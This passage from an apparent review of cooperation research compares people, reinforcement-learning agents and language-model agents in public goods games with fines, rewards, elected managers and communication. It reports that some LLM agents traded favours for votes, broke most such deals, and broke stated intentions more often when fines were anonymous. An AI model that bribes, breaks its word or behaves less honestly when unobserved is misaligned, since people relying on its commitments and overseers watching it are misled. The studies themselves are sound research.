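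*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines similar questions for language-model agents. Joel Leibo, who worked on both reinforcement-learning projects, is a co-author. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas, some with a selfish aim and some with a collective one, and to turn each strategy into code. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and aim was earning more.

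These games did not include punishment. In the larger groups, of 64 players, the population ended up mostly selfish and poor. Any sanction would have to overcome this pressure toward selfishness. It would also require better information than the players had, because each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round and couldn't identify the free riders to punish them.

### Qwen models in the standard punishment game

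Teo had language models play the punishment game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran with students. Each group consisted of four copies of one Qwen 2.5 model, and each copy could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other three.

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The Qwen models gave slightly less with punishment at every size:

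| Model size (parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
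| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Twelve tokens is a demanding benchmark, since punishment did not raise contributions at all among the students in Athens and Riyadh.

The targeting slope is the extra punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. Punishment can help only if the slope is negative. Contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens and each punishment point costs its target 3, so if the slope is measured in points, it must be below −0.2 for fines to make contributing worthwhile. Only the largest model had a slope that low. At 1.5 billion parameters, a player who contributed one more token lost 0.6 tokens on the contribution and nearly 2 more in fines.

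Some people also punish contributors, partly out of revenge. Teo found no sign of revenge in the models. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment dealt in the next stayed between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the three model sizes that punished contributors overall also did so in round one, before any agent had been punished. The third, the 7-billion model, began by punishing low contributors.

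The prompts, which Teo prints, may explain some of this. The punishment prompt lists the current round's contributions and the price of a point, but leaves out that the pot benefits everyone and who received points in earlier rounds. A model given only this prompt has little reason to treat a large contribution as good, and no information about past fines that would lead it to retaliate.

The printed prompts that ask for a contribution have a similar gap, since they never mention that anyone can be punished. This matters most for the 32-billion model. There, each extra token a player contributed reduced that player's fines by 0.75 tokens on average, slightly more than the 0.6 tokens it cost to contribute. Players who knew this and cared about their earnings should have contributed more. Contributions instead fell a little, but perhaps only because the players weren't told about the fines.

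Teo also called the same sanction a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment" to test whether the models were reacting to an unpleasant word. They don't seem to have been reacting to the word. Contributions were highest under "punishment" at three of the four sizes tested and lowest under it at the other.

Even so, the size of the effect varied greatly with the label. The contributions in the table come from the "deduction" version. With "points", the 14-billion model gave 5.92 tokens in the last round, a drop of 6.55, compared with 2.18 under "deduction". With "fee", the 7-billion model gave 16.03, slightly more than it gave without punishment. Teo gives no margins of error for these figures, so some of the variation may be chance.

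The results are also provisional because the study is a working draft and covers one older family of models. When the software could not read a model's answer, it recorded zero punishment, so the data may understate how much the models punished. Teo thinks this hardly affects the slopes and correlations, but randomly scattered zeros would pull both towards zero. The slopes also changed considerably with the wording, and Teo asks for a replication before anyone relies on them.

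### Punishment over several generations

In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, the most successful strategies were passed on. Twelve copies of a model started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. One member of each pair, the donor, could give up some units, and the other received twice that amount. No pair met again, so a donor could benefit from giving only if others saw its record and gave to it in turn. Each donor saw what its recipient had last given, what the beneficiary of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

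The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This process ran for ten generations. In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units.

Without punishment, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations, while those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little and those based on GPT-4o declined slightly. Adding punishment had a different effect on each model:

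| Model | Share of encounters with punishment | Effect on average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

Gemini's groups lost because every unit spent on punishment destroyed three, and agents could no longer double those units by donating them later.

Claude's gain is harder to explain, because its agents punished only a few times in thousands of encounters. They may have responded to the threat of punishment, since the prompt warned them that others could punish them too. Players in the 50-round human experiment also needed fewer fines as the game went on.

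Chance could also explain why more runs improved when punishment was available. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version only five times per model, and the outcome depended heavily on how a run began. Without punishment, cooperation took off in the three Claude runs where agents gave 50 to 54% of their units in the first generation, and failed in the two where they gave 44 and 47%. If punishment had no effect and two of the ten Claude runs were going to fail regardless, both failures would fall among the five runs without punishment 22% of the time.

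Claude's agents could also sanction a recipient they disapproved of by giving less, which saves the donor units instead of costing them. Players in a public goods game can't withhold from one person this way, because everyone shares the pot. Costly punishment may therefore have been largely unnecessary here, and we can't infer from its rarity how often Claude would punish a free rider in a public goods game.

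### Punishment in a shared fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025, later presented at AAMAS 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had ten agents fish in a shared lake that could hold 300 fish. Each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount and could punish one other agent. The fish then bred at a rate of 0.2 in the harsh version and 0.6 in the rich one. The prompts gave no formula for earnings, so agents had to learn from experience what overfishing would do.

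Agents saw one another's effort and total earnings, so they could learn from whoever was doing well. They also proposed community policies in plain language and voted for one. The punishment prompt included this policy, the agent's personal rule, and the question of whether to punish anyone who had violated these standards.

A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first villager starved or after 50 rounds, so a group could end it early by fishing too much or too little. In the rich lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often lasted nearly 50 rounds. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30, whether their starting instructions were selfish or altruistic. In the harsh lake, groups of these three models survived longer with altruistic instructions, while groups of smaller models collapsed early with either set of instructions.

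Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups with neither the vote nor information about others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only the information lasted 17.6, and those with only the vote lasted 27.1, or 38.2 if they started out selfish. Watching successful neighbours seems to have both helped and hurt, probably because a villager who overfishes looks successful until the lake is empty.

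The language models could punish in all of these runs, so comparing the runs can't show whether punishment helped. The researchers turned punishment off only in a separate simulation of simple rule-following agents, where cooperation collapsed sooner after punishment ended in round 15. This result confirms that enforcement helps in the simulated lake, but it doesn't show that language models can provide that enforcement.

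### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and no two of them isolate a single cause:

| Experiment | Who bears the punisher's cost | How a punisher knows whom to punish | Do successful strategies spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The target, whose loss goes to the punisher | A visible mark | No, each agent learns from its own rewards |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The punisher, who gets a built-in bonus | A prediction learned from public sanctions | No, each agent learns from its own rewards |
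| Teo | The punisher | This round's contributions | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | The punisher | The recipient's recent record | Yes, the richest half survive |
| Gupta and colleagues | Apparently nobody | Effort, earnings and an agreed policy | Partly, through observation |

The studies differ in the cost of punishing. Both reinforcement-learning projects gave agents an extra reason to punish. In the fishery, agents were told in the prompt that they would have to pay to punish, but the published parameter list sets that cost at zero. If the language-model runs used this value, the fishery had no second-order free-riding problem, and its villagers are hard to compare with Teo's players, who paid for each point.

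Punishers also need to know what counts as misconduct. A mark or an agreed policy settles this, but Teo's prompt left it undefined, and models of several sizes misidentified it. Identifying who did something is a separate problem. Agents in the fishery could follow a named villager over time, but agents in the donation game never met the same partner twice, so a punisher there could not benefit from any change in its target's behaviour.

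Selection by wealth should work against punishers. If an agent in the donation game spends one unit to destroy two of another agent's, it gains a unit on that agent but falls a unit behind the ten others. An agent that leaves the punishing to someone else is more likely to survive. Gemini's high rate of punishment suggests that a model's habits can outweigh this pressure, at least over ten generations. New agents also differed from the survivors they learned from. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's were often more generous and GPT-4o's less generous, so each new generation reintroduced the model's habits.

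The choice of model clearly matters, since the three models in the donation game faced identical rules. Teo's slopes change sign within a single model family and show no steady trend with model size. A developer can't assume that a larger model, or the next version of the same one, will punish the same players.

### Failing to punish and failing to respond

Punishment can fail because agents don't punish free riders, or because free riders don't contribute more after being punished. Contributions look equally low in both cases, but the remedies are different.

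The main difficulty with reinforcement-learning agents is getting them to punish. Once the agents in Köster and colleagues' study reliably punished rule-breakers, the rule-breakers learned to comply. A designer could therefore leave the learning agents unchanged and have a fixed program fine rule-breakers, as long as it does so consistently throughout training.

The evidence on language models doesn't separate the two problems as clearly. Most of Teo's models failed to punish the right players. The largest chose its targets better, but the punished players didn't respond, and they may not have known about the fines. Gemini's agents punished often and ended up poorer, which could mean that they chose bad targets, that the targets ignored the punishment, or that the damage from punishing exceeded any gain.

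Two simpler experiments would help. In one, a model would watch scripted players contribute different amounts, and the researcher would record which players it fines. In the other, a program would fine the model by a published rule, such as one point for every four tokens withheld. That rate makes full contribution the most profitable choice in the four-player game. If the model still kept its tokens, it would be failing to respond to the fines, and replacing the punishers with a better enforcer would not solve that problem.

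## Rewards, chosen institutions and elected enforcers

Peer punishment is difficult for players because they have to give up some of their own payoff to fine others, aim the fines at free riders, and stop before the losses exceed the gains. A designer can make this easier by letting players reward contributors, by letting them choose whether to be subject to sanctions, or by assigning enforcement to one player or a fixed rule.

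### What a reward does to the group's earnings

A fine always makes the group poorer in the round when somebody imposes it. The effect of a reward depends on how much the recipient gets for each token the giver spends:

| One token spent on | Change for the target | Change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| A fine that takes 3 | −3 | −4 |
| A reward that pays 1 | +1 | 0 |
| A reward that pays 3 | +3 | +2 |

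A reward that costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1 token only transfers tokens between players. Suppose two players in the four-player game contribute nothing and give each other 10 reward tokens every round. Each pays 10 and receives 10, so both have as many tokens as they would without rewards, and they still free ride on the other two. Frequent rewards therefore don't show that players are enforcing cooperation.

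These rewards can still encourage contributions if players give them only to contributors. A player gains 12 tokens by withholding 20, so contributors must receive over 12 more reward tokens than free riders. Three partners who each give a contributor 5 tokens would be enough. If everybody contributes, everybody pays 15 and receives 15, so the rewards cancel out. But a player who stops paying saves 15 tokens a round and may go on receiving 15. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* points out that this second-order free riding is a problem for rewards as well as fines. Rewards also have to continue for as long as the group wants contributions, whereas a group whose members fear fines may rarely have to impose one.

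In *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) tested rewards that give the recipient more than they cost the giver. They put 192 people in fixed groups of four and had them play the game from the earlier examples for 50 rounds, without telling them how many there would be. After each round, players in some groups could punish each other, some could reward and some could do both. Either action cost 4 tokens, and it lowered the target's earnings by 12 if it was a punishment or raised them by 12 if it was a reward. Players kept the same identifying number throughout and could see who had rewarded or punished them.

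Contributions fell in the groups that could neither reward nor punish, and stayed high in the groups that could do either or both. Reward worked about as well as punishment, though with only 10 or 11 groups of each kind, a modest difference could have gone undetected. In groups that had both options, people punished less over time and rewarded more. Eight of those 11 groups reached full contributions and full rewarding while punishing at most 5% of the time. The groups that were more willing to reward good contributors also contributed more, while willingness to punish low contributors made no detectable difference.

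Groups that could reward earned far more than groups that could only punish, but the rules made this likely. Two players who reward each other gain 8 tokens each per round, so a player with three such partners gains 24. When everyone contributes fully to the pot, each player gains only 12. Each player could have earned 44 tokens if the whole group had traded rewards and contributed nothing, compared with 32 if everyone had contributed fully without rewards. One group came close to this when its contributions collapsed but three of its six pairs kept rewarding each other.

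The fixed identities also mattered. A player who stopped rewarding a free rider saved 4 tokens and deprived the free rider of 12, the same amount the free rider had gained by withholding 20. Rand and colleagues note that rewards were largely ineffective in earlier experiments, which reshuffled identities or otherwise limited direct reciprocity.

### Gifts between learning programs

Reinforcement-learning researchers have given their agents a similar power. In 2020, Lupu and Precup introduced *gifting*, an added action that lets one agent reward another directly. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two common versions. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses as much as the recipient gains. In the budget version, each agent can give away up to a fixed amount per episode without losing any of its own reward.

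The zero-sum version works poorly in the four-player game. An agent loses 0.6 by contributing a token, so a gift must exceed 0.6 to make contributing worthwhile. The giver gets back only 0.4 from that token, so it loses at least 0.2 on every contribution it induces. Two givers who split the gift would each gain slightly, but each would gain more if the other gave all of it. Giving also lowers the agent's reward immediately, so, as with punishment, agents learning by trial and error tend to stop before recipients have learned to respond.

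A budget lets agents give gifts without losing any of their own reward, but the designer is then adding reward from outside. Agents can collect gifts without doing anything useful, so the designer has to exclude gifts when measuring how well the group does.

In 2020, Yang and colleagues introduced LIO, short for "learning to incentivize others". Each agent learns how much to reward the others for their actions, taking into account how its gifts will change their learning and eventually its own reward. This deals with the delay that discourages simple gifting. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out that LIO also requires each agent to observe all the others' actions. It proposes a successor, DRIVE, in which agents exchange rewards only in pairs and with others nearby. DRIVE is designed for settings where the rewards themselves change, which can make a gift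 of fixed size ineffective. For example, a gift of 1 outweighs a loss of 0.6 but is useless once the loss rises to 6.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) criticizes this line of research for treating a gift as a number added to the recipient's reward rather than as something the recipient needs for its task. Agents that belong to different companies can't write to each other's reward signals, so any gift between them would have to be of the second kind.

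### Choosing to live under sanctions

People can sometimes choose the rules they live under. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose at the start of every round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each experiment had 12 people and lasted 30 rounds. Each group played its own public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewards that paid 1 token or fines that took 3.

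*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the original experiment alongside a replication. In the original, 37% of the 84 participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and 93% did in the last. By then, members of that group were giving 19.3 of their 20 tokens, while people outside it gave 3.2. Members also earned more, 51.4 tokens a round compared with 41.9.

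Before round five, members of the sanctioning group earned about six tokens a round less than people outside it, much as fines made groups poorer early on in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. The group also attracted more generous people. Those who joined in round one gave 13.0 tokens, compared with 7.2 for the rest. This self-selection can't explain the final result, because by the end nearly everyone had joined and nearly everyone gave close to the maximum. The last-round comparison of members with outsiders is also lopsided, because only six people were still outside.

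Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results in five cities met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round. Members did not earn significantly more than non-members in Oxford or Warsaw. In Valencia, 92% chose sanctions, but members gave only 10.7 tokens, so people can evidently settle on an institution without making it work very well. Herrmann and colleagues found the most punishment of contributors in cities outside this sample, where the sanctioning group might have been less attractive.

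Groups can also vote on a rule that applies to everyone. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010) had groups decide whether to add rewards or punishments to a public goods game. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite this and a later voting experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran as evidence that groups can cooperate better when they organise themselves. Unlike with migration, the losing side in a vote can't leave and free ride elsewhere.

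### Language models given the same choice

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2006 experiment for language models. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds, with the original multiplier, rewards and fines. The agents could not communicate, and their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a relationship with a particular partner. The prompts explained the rules without giving the agents a goal.

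| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Fines per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% at the end | Near 0% at the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
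| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed less than the other four models, and their patterns of contribution differed. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero as its agents moved to the group without sanctions, where one agent explained that giving nothing earned the most. The o3-mini model at low and medium effort contributed roughly the same amount throughout, while o1-preview switched between cooperating and defecting. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each, and the others from five each.

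People fined more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. This may partly be because groups of Llama or GPT-4o had no free riders, by this definition, to fine. That can't explain the result for o1-mini, which had plenty. Fear of retaliation may also have contributed, since agents in the most cooperative groups mentioned it in 31% of their explanations for sanctioning decisions.

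The few fines that agents imposed reduced their earnings. Rewards cancel out across the group, so an agent's average earnings should be 40 tokens, plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus 4 for each fine. Llama's agents should have earned 51.2 tokens without fines but earned 46.8. About one fine per agent per round would explain the gap. GPT-4o's agents imposed almost no fines and earned the most of any model, although they contributed five fewer tokens than Llama's. At high effort, o3-mini's agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have earned if everyone had free-ridden.

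Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had no version without sanctions to compare with, so their results don't show that models sustain cooperation with rewards where people use fines. Their extra runs suggest that Llama would have contributed anyway. It gave between 92% and 95% of its tokens when they weakened the fines, made them more expensive, halved the endowment or changed the multiplier to 1.2 or 2.5. An agent responding to incentives should have changed how much it gave in at least some of these runs, so the rewards may have had little effect on contributions.

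All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later experiments suggest that their behaviour depended heavily on the game. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview did not cooperate at all in a game with punishment and a multiplier of 4 until they could send messages, whereas GPT-4o had given 69% of its tokens in the earlier game, where it could choose its institution. Punishment didn't raise contributions among Teo's Qwen models either. None of the later experiments let agents choose their institution, so they don't show whether newer reasoning models would still avoid the one with sanctions.

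### Putting one player in charge

A single enforcer avoids two problems of peer punishment, in which players may leave the punishing to each other or several players may fine the same free rider at once. In a study of 280 students, *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that third-party sanctions raised cooperation, especially when the third party could both reward and punish.

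Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave this role to language models in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five agents, told to maximise their own earnings, played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. One of them was the manager, and only the manager saw what each player gave. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine lowered the target's earnings by three tokens, and each token spent on a reward raised them by three.

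The manager pays for punishment personally, but it can be worth it. A player who withholds 20 tokens gains 13.6, and a fine that costs the manager 5 tokens more than cancels that gain. If the player then gives everything, the manager gets 6.4 tokens a round from the larger pot and recovers the cost after one round. The budget is enough to deter two complete free riders at a time, but not four.

Most of the increase in contributions among groups with managers came with the ability to talk. With neither a manager nor communication, groups of Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases and groups of Qwen Plus in 0%. With both, Grok rose to 100% and Qwen to between 56% and 76%. When Seyedin and colleagues let agents talk without a manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%.

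Mixed groups give a fairer comparison because their agents could talk both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, groups drawn from five of the six models contributed in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate was between 80% and 90% in every group that included Qwen, and 99.5% in the group that didn't. In unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two were giving almost nothing by the last round. A manager seems to help when there are free riders to control, but the unmanaged figures come from only two trials per group. "Contributing" here means giving any amount above zero, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% while giving only half its tokens.

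Good contributors did not always make good managers. Groups run by Claude earned the most, groups run by Grok earned nearly as much, and groups run by GPT-4o came fifth of six. Seyedin and colleagues say that GPT-4o rarely used its budgets. Leaving rewards unspent lowers a group's earnings, because every reward token a manager spends creates two new ones for the group, whoever receives it. A manager could therefore look effective by handing out rewards freely, without encouraging anyone to contribute.

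### What agents did to win and keep office

In the elected version, agents voted every five rounds after hearing speeches, and candidates could send private offers to voters. Seyedin and colleagues counted offers of favours in exchange for votes. Without a salary, Claude made 20 such offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round) and Qwen made 12, while the other models made none. A salary of 5 tokens a round raised the rates to 23.8 for Claude and 26 for Qwen. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok also started making such offers, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2, while GPT-4o still made none.

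Vote trading weakens enforcement if rewards go to supporters instead of contributors. Some offers avoided this problem. One of Claude's messages, for example, asked for a vote and promised to reward those who cooperated, which is roughly what a good manager should do. Most of the deals the researchers could trace were broken anyway, 39% by voters and 33% by managers, while 18% were honoured.

Secrecy may also have reduced honesty. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a stated intention to contribute when everyone could see the manager's decisions. When targets weren't told who had fined them, the three models broke their stated intentions in 2.0% to 4.3% of messages. These differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error.

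Elections rarely removed a manager. The sitting manager won all 27 elections in groups made up of one model and lost only 4 of 48 in mixed groups, where the job passed between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that elections fail to correct bad leadership, but elections had little room to improve results in their experiment. In single-model groups, replacing one copy of the model with another should make no difference, and the mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly. In the published earnings, averaged over the six models, agents finished 295 tokens above their starting balance with elected managers, 299 when the job rotated and 302 when one agent held it permanently.

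A better test would offer voters candidates who really differ. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) did this in a simulated commons, where some agents aimed to maximise the group's reward and others did not. Agents most often elected candidates who put the group first, and those leaders tended to be more cooperative in office. The candidates had little opportunity to hide their aims, which an agent built to win office might do.

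### Replacing the enforcer with a rule

Elected managers can use their discretion to bribe voters, but a program has no discretion. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, describes a programmed system in which one component monitors market signals and another escalates penalties in fixed steps.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, went further and changed the payoff itself, so that nobody has to punish anyone. Their agents are small language models that work on a task in turn, each seeing some or all of the earlier work. The last agent's output is the group's answer. Agent i receives

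R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n) × C − P × [C < B] + γ × (c_i/B) × C.

Here ℓ_i is the cost of the agent's effort, such as the tokens it uses, and C is the score of the final answer. All n agents share the benefit of C at a rate set by ρ. If C falls below a threshold B, each agent loses P as a penalty. These parts make up an ordinary public goods game with a threshold. The last term, which is new, multiplies the score of the agent's own work, c_i, by C, so an agent earns more when both scores are high.

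Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has only one equilibrium in which every agent's choice is optimal at its turn. In that equilibrium, all agents make an effort and the group passes the threshold.

The conditions are demanding. One requires the shared return on better work, ρ/n, to exceed the cost of producing it, even at maximum effort. In the standard public goods game, that would mean each player gets back more than 1 for every 1 they contribute, so nobody gains by free riding. The design therefore works by removing the dilemma, and Liang and colleagues say they did not set out to solve the classical public goods problem.

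Removing a dilemma with rewards can be expensive. In the four-player game, a bonus of just over 0.6 for each token contributed would make it best for each player to give everything, whatever the others did. If all four players contributed 20 tokens, the bonuses would come to 48 tokens a round, which is the entire gain from cooperation. A developer training its own agents can ignore this expense, because the bonus is only a number in the reward signal. Agents with different owners would need somebody to fund the bonus, or an enforced agreement to pay each other.

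The method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 79% to 93% for a group of three different models that each saw only the previous agent's work. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the group's accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, scored 92% on GSM8K when working alone with a few worked examples, so most of the gain there came from bringing the group up to the level of its best member. Some of the gain may also come from the reinforcement learning that accompanies the new payoff. Accuracy doesn't show whether any agent had been free riding before, since a weak answer can result from low ability or low effort.

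## Communication and promises

Fines, rewards and bonuses encourage cooperation by changing what players earn. Cheap talk does not change earnings, because messages are free and non-binding. In the four-player game, a player who promises 20 tokens and then keeps them still gains 12. A selfish player should therefore break the promise, and the other players should expect this and ignore the promise. Economists call an outcome in which players ignore each other's messages a babbling equilibrium.

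*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effects and found that communication raised people's cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can talk cooperates more than about 84% of people who can't. A later meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange put the effect of punishment at 0.70 standard deviations, although the two analyses drew on different experiments.

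The effect of communication was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages. The lower figure is the better guide for language-model agents, which usually communicate in text. Communication also helped larger groups more than smaller ones. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of experiments on people, Agranov finds this surprising because larger groups should be harder to coordinate through talk. She says the reason is still unclear.

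### Why people cooperate after talking

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to separate the possible reasons. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma once. They earned 8 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 12 and the other earned nothing. Defecting therefore paid 4 more whatever the partner did. The researchers varied when the partners met and what they could say:

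| Meeting | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Ten silent seconds, after choosing | 21% |
| Ten silent seconds, before choosing | 24% |
| Two minutes of talk before choosing, no promises allowed | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk before choosing | 77% |

Seeing the partner first made no significant difference. Talking without promises added 19 percentage points, and allowing promises added another 34.

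Promises were useful because people mostly kept them. Of the 74 people who could talk freely, 61 made a promise, and 54 of those 61 cooperated. Only 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated.

A promise can persuade the listener that the speaker will cooperate and make the speaker reluctant to defect. To tell these effects apart, He and colleagues asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate. They used the three conditions without promises to estimate how often people with a given expectation cooperated. From this, they predicted a cooperation rate of 62.4% among people who had talked freely. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. They attributed this difference, 26% of the total rise of 56 points, to commitment and the other 74% to recognising who would cooperate.

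People did get better at recognising cooperators. After talking freely, they rated partners who went on to cooperate 37 points more likely to do so than partners who went on to defect, compared with only 2 points after a silent meeting. But the 74% probably also includes some general optimism. People who knew they would be able to talk freely put the chance of cooperation at 52% before they had met their partner, compared with 38% in the first condition. Some people who had decided to defect may also have reported low expectations to justify their choice, which would make expectations look more important than they were.

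### Agreements with and without sanctions

People who share a fishery or a pasture have to keep an agreement for years, and every season they are tempted to break it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, published in 1992, pointed out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly made their own rules, watched one another and penalised those who broke them. This challenged an assumption political theorists have often made, that such agreements need an outside enforcer.

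Their laboratory experiments tested agreement and enforcement separately. Some groups sharing a common resource could only talk, once or repeatedly, others could only sanction each other, and a third set could do both. Agranov cites this work as evidence that face-to-face talk can sustain very high cooperation in shared-resource games. Talk and sanctions also seem to work well together, since chat was the best predictor of when punishment had a net benefit in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues.

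Artificial agents may not benefit from talk in the same ways. Recognition works only if cooperative agents say different things from uncooperative ones, and any program can produce a friendly sentence. Commitment works only if an agent is reluctant to break its word even when it would gain by breaking it. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such reluctance unless its designer rewards honesty. A language model may have learned to keep promises from human text, but that has to be tested. Talk can also help agents agree on a plan, which doesn't require honesty or good character if everyone already wants to follow the plan.

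### Coordination and restraint

In a stag hunt, talk only has to coordinate the players. Hunters can catch a stag if they all go after it, or each can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth more, but anyone who hunts it without the others gets nothing. If you believe that I will hunt the stag, you want to hunt it too, and then I have no reason to break my word. In a prisoner's dilemma, I gain by defecting even if you believe that I will cooperate, so talk also has to prevent defection.

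Experiments on people reflect this difference. According to Agranov, messages that state only an intended action work very well in two-player stag hunts where both players benefit equally. In social dilemmas, these messages have little or no effect, and communication helps only if people can write freely or meet in person.

Even in coordination games, the outcome can depend on who speaks. In one game Agranov describes, two players wanted to choose the same option but preferred different ones. They matched 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both could announce a choice and 95% when only one could. A single announcement gives both players a choice to follow, without a second one that might conflict with it.

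*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested language models on both kinds of problem. In a stag hunt with four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each agent could send one word. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

The results in a public goods game with punishment were less encouraging:

| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
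|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With four players and a multiplier of 4, each contributed token returns a full token to the player who gave it. Giving therefore costs nothing, so there is no dilemma, and talk only has to persuade agents to help the others for free. The multiplier of 1.6 does create a dilemma, and in that setting messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs by almost a third. Higher contributions increase what the group earns from the pot, so the loss must have come from extra punishment. The researchers suggest that agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

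### Why learned signals may mean nothing

Reinforcement-learning agents face an earlier problem, because they usually start without a shared language. Suppose agents in the four-player game can send a signal. At first they send it at random, so it doesn't predict what they will do, and a listener gains nothing by responding to it. As long as listeners ignore the signal, a sender gains nothing by using it consistently. Sender and listener would have to change at about the same time for either to benefit, and trial and error makes that unlikely.

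Even if the agents got past this problem, the signal might not last. Suppose that, by luck, one partner starts contributing 20 tokens whenever it hears X. This gives the sender 8 tokens, whether or not the sender contributes too. Since X is free, the sender learns to send it all the time and to keep its own tokens, which earns it another 12. The partner loses 12 tokens each time it responds, so it learns to stop. The agents then return to babbling, this time because the sender gained by sending X without contributing.

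In a stag hunt, a signal is more likely to survive once it has a meaning, because a sender does best by hunting the stag if its partners believe the signal. The agents still have to discover the signal, but language models can skip that step because they already share a language.

### Promises that models did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models would stick to a public announcement when they could act privately. The experiment covered six one-shot games with three to five players: a public goods game, a fishing commons, a shared restaurant bill, a volunteering problem, a bar that becomes unpleasant when crowded, and a team project whose success depends on the least effort anyone makes.

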